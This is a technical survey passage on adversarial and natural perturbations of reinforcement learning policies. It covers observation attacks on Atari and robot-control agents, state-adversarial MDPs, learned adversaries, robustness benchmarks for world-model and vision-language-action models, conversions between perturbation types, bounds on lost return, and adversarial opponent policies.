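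Huang and colleagues attacked policies for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, trained with three algorithms. Perturbations limited to $\epsilon = 0.001$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, often cut the return by half or more. DQN policies tended to be the most vulnerable. A change of 0.001 is too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image, whose brightness levels are about 0.004 apart, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers after the software had read the image. The result is therefore better evidence of the network's sensitivity than of what an attacker could do through a camera.

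Concentrating the same total change in a few pixels did the most damage, and in Pong it produced a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations computed on one policy usually worked on another trained for the same game, although less well, so an attacker does not need the exact network. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) reported early results showing that retraining with random noise or gradient-sign perturbations made agents more resistant to the gradient-sign attack.

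### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave these attacks a formal model, the *state-adversarial MDP*. It adds one element to an ordinary MDP, a set $B(s)$ of states that an adversary may report when the true state is $s$. The adversary is a function $\nu$ with $\nu(s) \in B(s)$, and the policy acts on the report:

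$$a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s)), \qquad s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s, a).$$

The true state appears only in the second expression. In most experiments, $B(s)$ contains every state whose components are all within $\epsilon$ of the true state's.

Here, the adversary picks the observation that is worst for the particular policy under test. Ordinary sensor noise, by contrast, has the same distribution whatever the policy does. In a robust MDP, the adversary instead changes where the robot goes, and the policy observes the result correctly.

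For a frozen policy, the worst-case value of each state satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[r(s,a) + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

When there are few states, a tester can solve this by repeated substitution, which converges to the true worst case from any starting guess.

### Why there may be no best memoryless policy

In an ordinary MDP, some memoryless policy is at least as good as every other policy from every state, and that policy can be deterministic. Zhang and colleagues proved that both claims can fail in a state-adversarial MDP. Their counterexample has three states, but two are enough to show the idea.

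Suppose an episode lasts one step and starts in state A or state B. Moving left earns a point in A, and moving right earns a point in B. The adversary may report either state as the other.

| Policy | Worst-case return from A | Worst-case return from B |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the report | 0 | 0 |
| Always go left | 1 | 0 |
| Always go right | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The policy that is perfect without an adversary becomes the worst of the four. No deterministic policy earns at least 0.5 from both states, so randomness can help. But going left beats the coin toss in A, and going right beats it in B.

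To prove that no policy is best everywhere, let $p$ be the probability of going left after the report "A" and $q$ the probability after "B". In state A, the adversary sends whichever report makes left less likely, so the return is $\min(p,q)$. In state B, the return is $1-\max(p,q)$. These returns sum to at most 1, but a policy that was best in both states would need a total of 2. A designer therefore has to decide which state matters more, for example by weighting each by how often episodes start there.

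Memory can help in longer episodes because earlier reports give clues about the current state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on a small grid with a goal and several traps, where the adversary could report any neighbouring square. The agent's policy, which used no neural network, was perfect when the reports were correct, but the adversary repeatedly sent it into a trap. A policy with eight memory states almost always reached the goal against the same adversary, though a new adversary trained against that policy might have done better.

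The grid also matters for interpreting tests, because a low return under false observations does not necessarily mean the network is erratic. When two states are indistinguishable, even the best policy loses some return.

### Learned adversaries

The gradient-sign method perturbs the observation to make the policy's current choice less likely. It doesn't account for whether the new action is harmful or how it affects later steps. A learned adversary can plan ahead because its training objective is the return of the whole episode.

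In the 2021 paper, the frozen policy becomes part of the adversary's environment, as in Nie and colleagues' far-sighted attack on actions. The adversary is a second network that receives the true state and outputs a change to it, which the program trims to fit inside $B(s)$. A standard algorithm such as PPO trains this network over many episodes, which requires running the frozen policy but not computing its gradients.

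The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. The "action" attack searches for the reported observation that changes the current action most, and the "value" attack searches for the one that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. "Smoothed PPO" is the robust training method from the 2020 paper. It penalises changes in the action distribution within $B(s)$ because the paper bounds the loss in return in terms of the size of those changes.

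| Robot and training | No attack | Random noise | Action | Value | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2D, PPO | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2D, smoothed PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, smoothed PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
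| HalfCheetah, smoothed PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

Within each row, every attack had the same size limit. Random noise reduced the ordinary Ant's return by 7%, while the learned adversary made it move backwards and finish with a negative return. The comparison omits the gradient-sign method, but it would probably do no better than the action attack, which has a similar aim and takes several gradient steps instead of one. The experimenters tuned the value and learned attacks and reported the lowest return each achieved, which accounts for some of those two attacks' advantage.

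Robust training can lower a policy's return when there is no attack. The smoothed HalfCheetah policy lost only 17% of its return under the learned attack, but it started with about half the return of the ordinary policy. Alternately training the policy and a learned adversary, with a memory network and the same smoothing penalty, gave a better compromise. The return was 6,157 without an attack and 4,806 under the worst of hundreds of adversaries. Memory alone did not protect the policy, as an ordinary HalfCheetah policy with memory fell to −886.

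Simply adding attacked observations to the training data can fail. In the 2020 paper, a Hopper policy trained with attacks on half its steps scored 174 even without an attack, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO. Smoothing worked much better, including on Atari. When every pixel could change by up to one brightness level out of 255, an ordinary DQN policy's score on Bank Heist dropped from 1,308 to 56, while a smoothed policy's score dropped from 1,245 to 1,006. Some versions of this training also give *certificates*, mathematical guarantees that no change within the limit can alter a particular action.

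### Robust training and natural changes

A certificate covers only the changes inside $B(s)$, and most changes to a real camera's images are outside it. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) asked whether policies with this training also withstand ordinary visual changes. The example of blurred and shifted images in Korkmaz's later survey comes from this work.

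The first experiment used policies with ordinary training in five Atari games. It compared a computed attack with six simple alterations to the image: brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, a shift of one or two pixels, a change of perspective, and compression artefacts. The same alteration applied throughout an episode and required no knowledge of the policy. Korkmaz scored the damage as

$$\mathcal I = \frac{\text{score without the change} - \text{score with the change}}{\text{score without the change} - \text{lowest possible score}},$$

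so 0 means no loss and 1 means total failure. Each result averages ten runs.

Small changes to the image ruined the policies. Rotating the Bank Heist image by 1.4 degrees gave a damage score of 0.997, and shifting the Pong image by at most two pixels gave 1.0. In James Bond, a change in brightness and contrast scored 0.91, against 0.45 for the computed attack. The change was also harder to notice: on a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity, its distance from the original image was 0.011, against 0.262 for the attack. However, the computed attack was fairly weak, because it searched for the smallest change that would alter the current action and did not plan for the return as a learned adversary does.

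Korkmaz then tested two forms of robust training, the smoothing method for DQN (SA-DDQN) and a related method called RADIAL. These are the damage scores at the settings from the first experiment:

| Change | Bank Heist: SA-DDQN | Bank Heist: RADIAL | Bank Heist: ordinary | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
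| Compression artefacts | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nearly every policy fails nearly every test, so this table can't be used to rank the training methods. The one large difference favours robust training. In Bank Heist, blur barely changed the smoothed policy's performance but destroyed the ordinary policy's.

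Korkmaz's main conclusion is based on a second set of tests, which varied the strength of the changes. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made the adversarially trained policy collapse, but had a negligible effect on the ordinary one. Korkmaz reports that ordinary policies also held up better across a wide range of settings for contrast, rotation and compression artefacts.

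Korkmaz's explanation is that computed attacks mostly add fine-grained patterns, which have high spatial frequency, while a change in brightness affects the whole image, so training against computed attacks may leave a policy more exposed to brightness changes. The measurements support the claim about the images but do not establish that this difference in spatial frequency is why the policies failed.

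Korkmaz's results don't break the guarantees of certified training. Zhang and colleagues promised protection only within a stated limit, which in their Atari experiments was one brightness level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Korkmaz's smallest damaging change is about three times that. But the limit doesn't explain why the robust policy did worse than an ordinary one outside it. The brightness result shows that robustness to bounded changes can come at the expense of robustness to natural ones, although the blur result shows that this doesn't always happen.

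### Attacks and defences on sensor readings

Testers also attack observations that are not images. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested policies that receive short lists of sensor readings, with eight numbers for landing a spacecraft in LunarLander and 25 for driving in Highway. They used perturbation limits up to 0.05 and divided the average return across those limits by the return without an attack, so a score of 1 means no loss.

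The ten-step gradient-sign method was not always more harmful than the one-step method. On LunarLander, DQN scored 0.793 under the one-step attack and 0.848 under the ten-step attack, while SAC scored 0.967 and 0.590. Extra steps increase the attacker's loss function more, but that function measures how far the current decision has moved, not how much return the policy will lose. The two algorithms' scores are not directly comparable, because the attacks limited the largest single change for DQN and the overall length of the change for SAC.

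Two results in the benchmark probably don't show robustness, although they appear to. The PPO policy for LunarLander scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, apparently better than without it. This policy had learned the task poorly, and Mohan and colleagues attribute the gain to noise that happened to help. In Highway, PPO scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, including defences that distorted the observations badly enough to cripple SAC. The simplest explanation is that the Highway policy makes little use of its observations.

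The defences altered each observation before it reached the policy. Averaging the last three readings raised SAC's score on LunarLander under the ten-step attack from 0.590 to 0.752. On Highway, where the attack alone had done no damage, the same averaging cut SAC's score from about 1.00 to 0.53, which contradicts Mohan and colleagues' description of the method as consistently strong. A detector that replaced suspicious readings with older ones lowered DQN's score on LunarLander to −2.02. Any test of a defence should therefore include a run without an attack.

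### Agents with world models

Some newer agents process images through a *world model* before choosing an action. The model compresses each image into an internal state, carries that state forward in memory, and predicts how it will change. The agent learns its policy largely from these predictions. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four such agents, all variants of Dreamer, on 20 simulated control tasks.

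Because these agents have several internal parts, an attacker can choose which to disturb. The benchmark defines five targets, each attacked through small changes to the image. The right-hand column shows how many times attacking each target did the most damage, across 80 combinations of agent and task.

| What the attacker tries to increase | Most damaging in |
|---|---|
| The fall in the agent's estimate of future reward | 32 |
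| The randomness of its actions | 28 |
| The difference from the action distribution it would otherwise have had | 12 |
| The mismatch between the internal state inferred from the image and the one predicted from memory | 4 |
| The distance that the internal state moves | 4 |

Testing only the third target, the closest to the original gradient-sign attack, would have missed the worst result in 68 of the 80 cases. A trained Dreamer agent selects actions with its policy network and does not use its reward estimate, so the attack on the first target presumably succeeds by shifting the internal state that both share.

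Random noise was again a poor substitute for a targeted attack. On a scale where 1 is a perfect result at every noise level, the original Dreamer scored 0.92 on robot-arm tasks with random noise and 0.55 when the attack targeted the mismatch with memory. Dreamer-Pro scored lowest overall, but on the locomotion and balance tasks it was also the weakest agent without any attack. The benchmark divides every agent's score by the same constant, so some of that gap comes from Dreamer-Pro's weaker performance without an attack rather than from lower robustness.

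Timing mattered too. These are the scores of R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four, on four tasks under the memory-mismatch attack:

| Frames attacked | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.607 |
| First half of the episode | 0.763 |
| Second half | 0.826 |
| Every second frame | 0.804 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.959 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.964 |

Zhang, Tan and colleagues conclude that early attacks corrupt the agent's memory and that frequent clean images restore it. The results fit the second claim well. The first is less certain, because an early mistake also puts the robot in a worse position, which would lower the return even of an agent with no memory. The perturbation limits in this experiment went up to 0.12, or about 30 of 255 brightness levels if pixels run from 0 to 1, compared with a single level in the Atari work.

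Compressing or filtering the images recovered some of the lost performance when the attacker did not know about the defence, but much of this benefit disappeared when the attacker accounted for it.

### Robot policies that take images and instructions

The largest tests of natural changes now involve *vision-language-action* models, networks that receive camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them in a simulator. Most learned by imitating demonstrations, so they fall outside reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The exception is RIPT-VLA, which refines a model called OpenVLA-OFT with reinforcement learning.

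Five of the seven kinds of change in *LIBERO-Plus* alter what the model receives. The other two, object positions and the arm's starting posture, alter the true state. The table gives success rates, in per cent, under the first five.

| Model | Original | Camera | Lighting | Background | Blur and fog | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 81.5 |
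| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 80.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 61.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 71.8 |

The original scores lie within about three points of each other, but with a moved camera they range from 4% to 60%. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference, since RIPT-VLA scores within three points of OpenVLA-OFT in every column. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but some camera positions were up to 75 degrees away from the original, which might be hard for a person too.

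When every camera image was black, success fell almost to zero. When only the main camera was black, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts, so they relied heavily on the close-up view. This is probably why changes in lighting, which affect the main view most, harmed their performance so little.

The models scored fairly well with reworded instructions because they ignored the instructions. When Fei and colleagues replaced the instruction with a blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one set of tasks. They then changed the instruction to name a different object from the usual one, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the arm typically reached for the original object. A perturbation test can't distinguish ignoring an instruction from understanding it, so a tester also needs a case in which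 the policy must change its behaviour to respond correctly.

In tests with 2,000 repetitions per condition, OpenVLA-OFT consistently succeeded less often under two combined changes than it would have if their effects were independent. For example, if one change preserves 60% of successes and another preserves 80%, independent effects would together preserve 48%.

Further training on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied cameras, lighting and noise removed much of the loss. A version of OpenVLA-OFT rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, and from 78.6% to 89.3% with blur and fog. The training used different settings from the test but the same kinds of change, so the results give little evidence about kinds that the designers did not think of.

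Later models have raised the scores further. *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8% across all seven kinds of change, against 79.5% for the retrained model of 2025, but it did not solve the problem of camera viewpoint. Results also depend on the underlying pretrained network. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared a new training method with a baseline on 1,506 shared tasks, using different pretrained networks. With Ovis-U1, only the new method succeeded in 71 camera tests, and only the baseline succeeded in 9. With Wan, the counts were 31 and 28.

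### Easy access and a poor measure of size

Testers can apply noise, offsets, blur and computed changes without access to the simulator, even to a physical robot's camera feed. Gradient attacks need the network's weights or a similar network as a substitute. Learned adversaries need neither the weights nor a substitute, but they take a full training run for each policy. Scene changes are harder to make. Fei and colleagues had to edit the simulator's files to move the camera, lights and background textures, because no simple operation on the finished image would reproduce the new view.

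The harder problem is deciding which changes count as small. Most attacks limit the largest change to any pixel, which makes calculation easier but has little to do with what the image shows. If a white ball on a black background moves by one pixel, the pixels at its edges change by the full brightness range, although the game looks the same to a person. A limit of one brightness level excludes that shift and also a slight brightening of the whole screen. Yet it allows patterns that no camera would produce by accident, such as those that cut the Bank Heist score from 1,308 points to 56. Raising the limit doesn't solve this, because in Pong a limit big enough to cover ordinary changes in lighting could also let an attacker hide the ball, and then no policy could be expected to hit it.

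## When one kind of perturbation can be rewritten as another

When a walking robot starts putting its foot down in the wrong place, a joint sensor may be giving false readings, a motor may be executing commands badly, or the floor may have changed. It may be impossible to tell which from the robot's movements alone, because all three can produce exactly the same behaviour in a frozen policy. A test that is easier to run can therefore sometimes replace a harder one. However, the replacement works in only one direction, and it can fail once the policy starts learning again.

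### One step as a product

In each step the policy receives an observation $o$ and chooses an action $a$, the motors execute an action $\tilde a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$. For a memoryless policy, the probability of all this is a product of four factors:

$$\Pr(o, a, \tilde a, s' \mid s) = \phi(o \mid s)\;\pi(a \mid o)\;\chi(\tilde a \mid a)\;P(s' \mid s, \tilde a).$$

Here $\phi(o \mid s)$ is the probability of observing $o$ in state $s$, which allows for a noisy sensor, and $\chi(\tilde a \mid a)$ is the probability that the motors execute $\tilde a$ when the policy selects $a$. In the nominal environment, the observation is correct and $\tilde a = a$. An observation perturbation replaces $\phi$, a policy perturbation replaces $\pi$ or $\chi$, and a transition perturbation replaces $P$.

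Summing the product over $o$, $a$ and $\tilde a$ gives the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. If two tests give the same sum for every pair of states, each sequence of states has the same probability in both. If the average reward in each state also matches, so does the expected return. One could then tell which factor the tester had changed only from a log of the observations and commands.

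### From observations to actions to transitions

An observation perturbation replaces $\phi$ with $\hat\phi$. Adding up the ways in which the policy could arrive at each action gives

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{o} \hat\phi(o \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid o).$$

Every observation perturbation of a frozen memoryless policy is equivalent to some policy perturbation, because a robot that received correct observations and chose actions from $\hat\pi$ would behave the same as one with perturbed observations. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula for $\hat\pi$ to random noise. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about deliberate attacks.

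The second conversion turns $\hat\pi$ into a change in the environment. For every command $a$, let

$$\hat P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \hat\pi(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, b), \qquad \hat r(s, a) = \sum_{b} \hat\pi(b \mid s)\,r(s, b).$$

In this environment, the commanded action has no effect, and the state changes as if $\hat\pi$ had chosen the action. The reward needs adjusting because it can depend on the action. For example, Walker2D penalises torque, and without the adjustment it would penalise the commanded torque instead of the applied torque. Zhang and colleagues use a similar construction in their work on the state-adversarial MDP to prove that finding the worst observation adversary for a frozen policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

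Rewriting an observation perturbation as a policy perturbation is more complicated when the policy has memory. A false reading at step 10 can stay in a network's memory and change its action at step 50, so the equivalent policy perturbation has to include a record of what the network's memory would contain after the false reading.

### A three-state example

A small example shows what the conversions preserve. A robot on a narrow path is at the centre, at the edge or fallen. It earns 1 point per step until it falls, and the discount factor is 0.9. It has two actions:

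| Position | Straight | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | Stays at the centre (90%) or drifts to the edge (10%) | Moves to the edge |
| Edge | Falls | Moves to the centre |

Policy A goes straight at the centre and corrects at the edge. Policy B always corrects, so it alternates between the two positions. Neither falls, so each has a value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ from the centre.

Three tests each interfere with probability 0.1 at every step. The observation test shows the policy the wrong position, the action test swaps the chosen action for the other one, and the transition test replaces the robot's move with a move one place outward.

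For policy A, all three tests have the same effect. A false reading makes A choose the other action, which is exactly what the action test does. At the centre, the other action moves the robot to the edge, and at the edge it makes the robot fall, so both match the outward move. In every test, A stays at the centre with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and otherwise reaches the edge. From the edge it returns with probability 0.9 and otherwise falls. Its values at the centre and edge therefore satisfy

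$$V_C = 1 + 0.9\,(0.81\,V_C + 0.19\,V_E), \qquad V_E = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.9\,V_C,$$

which gives $V_C = 8.84$.

For policy B, the tests have different effects:

| Test | B's next position from the centre | B's next position from the edge | Value of B | Value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Edge | Centre | 10 | 10 |
| Observation | Edge | Centre | 10 | 8.84 |
| Action | Edge (91%) or centre (9%) | Centre (90%) or fallen (10%) | 7.12 | 8.84 |
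| Transition | Edge | Centre (90%) or fallen (10%) | 7.01 | 8.84 |

B does better than A on the observation test but worse on the other two. False readings don't affect B because it ignores its observations. But without interference, B spends half its time at the edge, where one wrong move is fatal, while A spends about 9% of its time there. A tester who ran only the observation test would choose B, which performs worse with faulty motors and outward pushes.

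Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that observation noise does not reduce the expected return of a policy with the same action distribution in every state. Such a policy would perform badly in most tasks, so they search for robust policies only among those whose return without noise is close to the best.

Rewriting a test preserves a frozen policy's score but can change the best attainable return. In the observation test, B scores 10, so A's loss of 1.16 was avoidable. In the other two tests, A's 8.84 is the best attainable score, because correcting is the only reasonable command at the edge and going straight is the best way to stay away from it.

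### Why the conversions do not run backwards

A false observation can only make a frozen policy take an action that it would choose for some observation. No false reading can make B go straight, so no observation test can reproduce the action test for B. Sun and colleagues define the set of policies that an attacker can create by altering observations within a limit, and note that this set depends on the policy under attack.

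They also use the conversion to reduce the computation an attack needs. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, while the image has thousands of pixels, so planning over actions is a much smaller problem. One network learns which way to shift the action distribution, and a separate search then finds the image change that shifts it furthest in that direction. This method did more damage than earlier attacks in their Atari and simulated-robot experiments.

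Sun and colleagues conclude that an agent robust to policy perturbations is also robust to attacks on its observations and actions. This is true only if the policy perturbations are large enough to include the ones that false observations cause. Policy A reverses its decision whenever its reading is wrong, so a tiny change in a sensor signal that made the centre look like the edge would cause the largest possible change in its action.

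Turning a transition perturbation into a policy perturbation can also fail, because changing the policy cannot produce an outcome that none of the available actions produces. The outward move in the example can be converted because it has the same effect as "correct" at the centre and "straight" at the edge. If part of the path could collapse under a robot at the centre, neither action would reproduce the fall. In general, a transition perturbation can be converted for a frozen policy only if the rewards match and, in every state, the new next-state distribution is a weighted average of those the available actions already produce.

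Approximate conversions may still be useful. Nie and colleagues list differences between simulation and reality among the causes of action perturbations, along with control errors and outside disturbances.

### What changes when the policy can learn

The formula for $\hat\pi$ contains the frozen policy $\pi$, so the converted test is correct only for that policy. In the example, false readings affect A in the same way as swapped actions. If a developer therefore retrains A with swapped actions, the best possible result is 8.84, because A is already optimal under that perturbation. Retraining with false readings could instead produce a policy like B, which scores 10.

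Motor faults are an exception. If the motors change a command according to a fixed rule $\hat\chi$, the transitions become

$$\hat P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{\tilde a} \hat\chi(\tilde a \mid a)\,P(s' \mid s, \tilde a).$$

This formula does not contain $\pi$, so the two tests remain equivalent during retraining, provided the reward changes to match. Tessler and colleagues use the same reasoning to treat one of their action-robust MDPs as a special case of a robust MDP.

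An adversary that adapts to the policy makes the difference larger. In Zhang and colleagues' three-state counterexample, with a discount factor of 0.99, false reports cut the value of the best policy from 100 to 0 by making it choose the wrong action every time. For the frozen policy, this is the same as a motor that always swaps the two actions. Retraining could easily fix the swap, since the policy would learn to command the opposite action and return to a value of 100. Retraining against the adversary is much harder, because the adversary can choose new false reports for every new policy. False reports don't affect a policy that chooses between the actions by coin toss, but its value is only 50.

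### Bounds on the lost return

Before running a test, a tester can put a simple upper limit on how much return a small change to the policy or the transitions could lose. Let $e$ be the largest total variation distance between the original and perturbed distributions in any state, so that no event's probability changes by more than $e$. If a quantity ranges from 0 to $L$, its average then changes by at most $eL$.

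With rewards between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference in any state's value between the nominal and perturbed runs. Changing the action distribution for one step can cost at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. The remaining steps can cost at most $\Delta$, discounted once. Therefore

$$\Delta \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

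If the transitions change instead, the reward for the current step stays the same and the damage starts one step later:

$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Both limits also follow from the *simulation lemma*, a standard result on how errors in an environment model affect estimates of a policy's value. Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the lemma's bound can be very loose. In the path example, $e = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the transition bound allows a loss of 9 out of a maximum return of 10. The actual losses in the transition test were 1.16 for A and 2.99 for B.

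The bound is loose partly because it counts the same damage more than once. It allows a further tenth of the probability to go astray at every step, so after eleven steps more than all of it has gone. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the two state distributions still overlaps. After $t$ steps, at least $(1-e)^t$ must overlap, which gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}.$$

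In the example, this bound is 4.74. No general bound based only on $e$ and $\gamma$ can be lower, because a robot with a 10% chance of falling at every step, wherever it stood, would lose exactly that much. A and B lose less because they can fall only from the edge.

At higher discount factors, the simple bounds are useful only for very small perturbations. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy bound is $10{,}000\,e$ and the maximum return is 100, so the bound is uninformative once $e$ reaches 1%.

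For observations, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss caused by the worst adversary:

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\big] \le 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\; \max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big).$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, $B(s)$ is the set of states that the adversary may report, and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is total variation distance. The bound depends on how much the actions change, not how much the observations change, so it is in effect a bound for policy perturbations. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the constant multiplying the distance is 182.

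For policy B, the distance is zero, and the bound correctly predicts no loss. For policy A, the distance is 1, so the bound is 182, although A has only 10 points to lose. An adversary that lied at every step would reduce A's value to 1.9, because A would move to the edge and then fall.

The published constant also seems to contain a small error. The proof averages the immediate loss over the states the policy visits, but leaves out the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ needed to turn that average into a total for the episode. Restoring the factor gives $2/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 200, for rewards between −1 and 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, the published 182 is still valid because the policy bound above gives a smaller constant, 100.

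### Random actions in training and changed dynamics

The conversions apply to frozen policies, but there is a separate result about whether randomness in a policy's actions during training can protect it against changed dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, study *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes SAC. These methods maximise

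$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right],$$

where the entropy $\mathcal H$ measures how widely the policy spreads its choices and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus for doing so.

Eysenbach and Levine prove that this kind of training maximises a lower bound on the policy's worst-case score over a set of altered transition functions. The set contains the functions whose distance from the original, averaged over the policy's episodes, stays within a limit. The distance is large when a likely transition becomes very unlikely. The limit allows large changes in a few states or small changes in many. For discrete actions, the limit is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over an episode, so a larger $\alpha$ should protect against larger changes.

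The guarantee comes with a condition that is easy to miss. To protect a reward $r$, the developer has to train on a more pessimistic one:

$$\bar r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \frac{1}{T}\log r(s_t, a_t) + \mathcal H[s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t].$$

The logarithm penalises very low rewards especially heavily. The second term adds more reward in states where the outcome is already uncertain, and calculating it requires knowing the dynamics unless every state is equally random. The theorem requires positive rewards and finite entropy in the next state, so it does not directly cover a simulator with deterministic physics, such as Walker2D. Eysenbach and Levine note that their set of perturbations differs from the ones robustness researchers normally use, and that the protection may not extend to those.

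They used ordinary rewards in their experiments and still found a benefit. They trained one policy with SAC and another with TD3, which has no entropy bonus, to push a puck to a goal, and then added an obstacle. The TD3 policy always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The SAC policy used many routes, some of which still reached the goal. In a task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole, an optimiser searched for the most harmful hole position. Both kinds of policy succeeded almost every time after small shifts. Only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded after shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm, and neither coped with larger ones.

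When the experimenters moved the puck partway through an episode, only the policy trained with the largest entropy bonus (the largest $\alpha$) withstood the larger disturbances. Adding random noise to a standard policy's actions was not a substitute for this training. In a navigation task, the noise got the policy past a new obstacle but also sent it into heavily penalised areas. The maximum-entropy policy had learned to act predictably near those areas and more randomly elsewhere.

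These results are about how to train a policy, so they don't justify replacing a transition test with a random-action test. Schott and colleagues consider such methods suitable for handling smooth uncertainties in the environment, but not usually for defending against specific attacks.

### Opponents that cause harm by being seen

In a game between two robots, a change of opponent is formally a transition perturbation. If the opponent chooses action $c$ with probability $\pi_{\text{opp}}(c \mid s)$, the other robot faces the transition function

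$$\hat P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_c \pi_{\text{opp}}(c \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a, c).$$

The opponent could win by getting in the other robot's way, or by moving its body into a position that makes the other robot's policy output bad actions. In the second case, the other robot loses because of what it observes, even though its observations are accurate.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, found a way to separate these two explanations. They trained new opponents to beat frozen policies that had learned simulated sports by playing against copies of themselves. The opponents trained for less than 3% as many steps as the policies they attacked.

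In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. The normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86%, although it never stood up. It fell into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner then fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observation with fixed values from a typical starting position. The blocker and the physics stayed the same.

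| Runner | Win rate of normal blocker | Win rate of adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the blocker's position | 47% | 86% |
| Receives fixed values instead | 78% | At most 1% |

Hiding the normal blocker made the runner worse, as expected, but hiding the adversarial blocker let the runner win 99% of the time. The adversary was therefore winning almost entirely through the runner's observations. If the runner had kept losing, the cause could have been either physical interference or the loss of useful information.

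Unfamiliar behaviour does not explain the result either. Opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of the time in this game, so the adversary had found positions that specifically harmed this runner.

After the runner trained against the adversarial blocker, the blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversary also lay on the ground, but it won by tripping the runner.

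## Choosing the size of a perturbation and interpreting the loss of return

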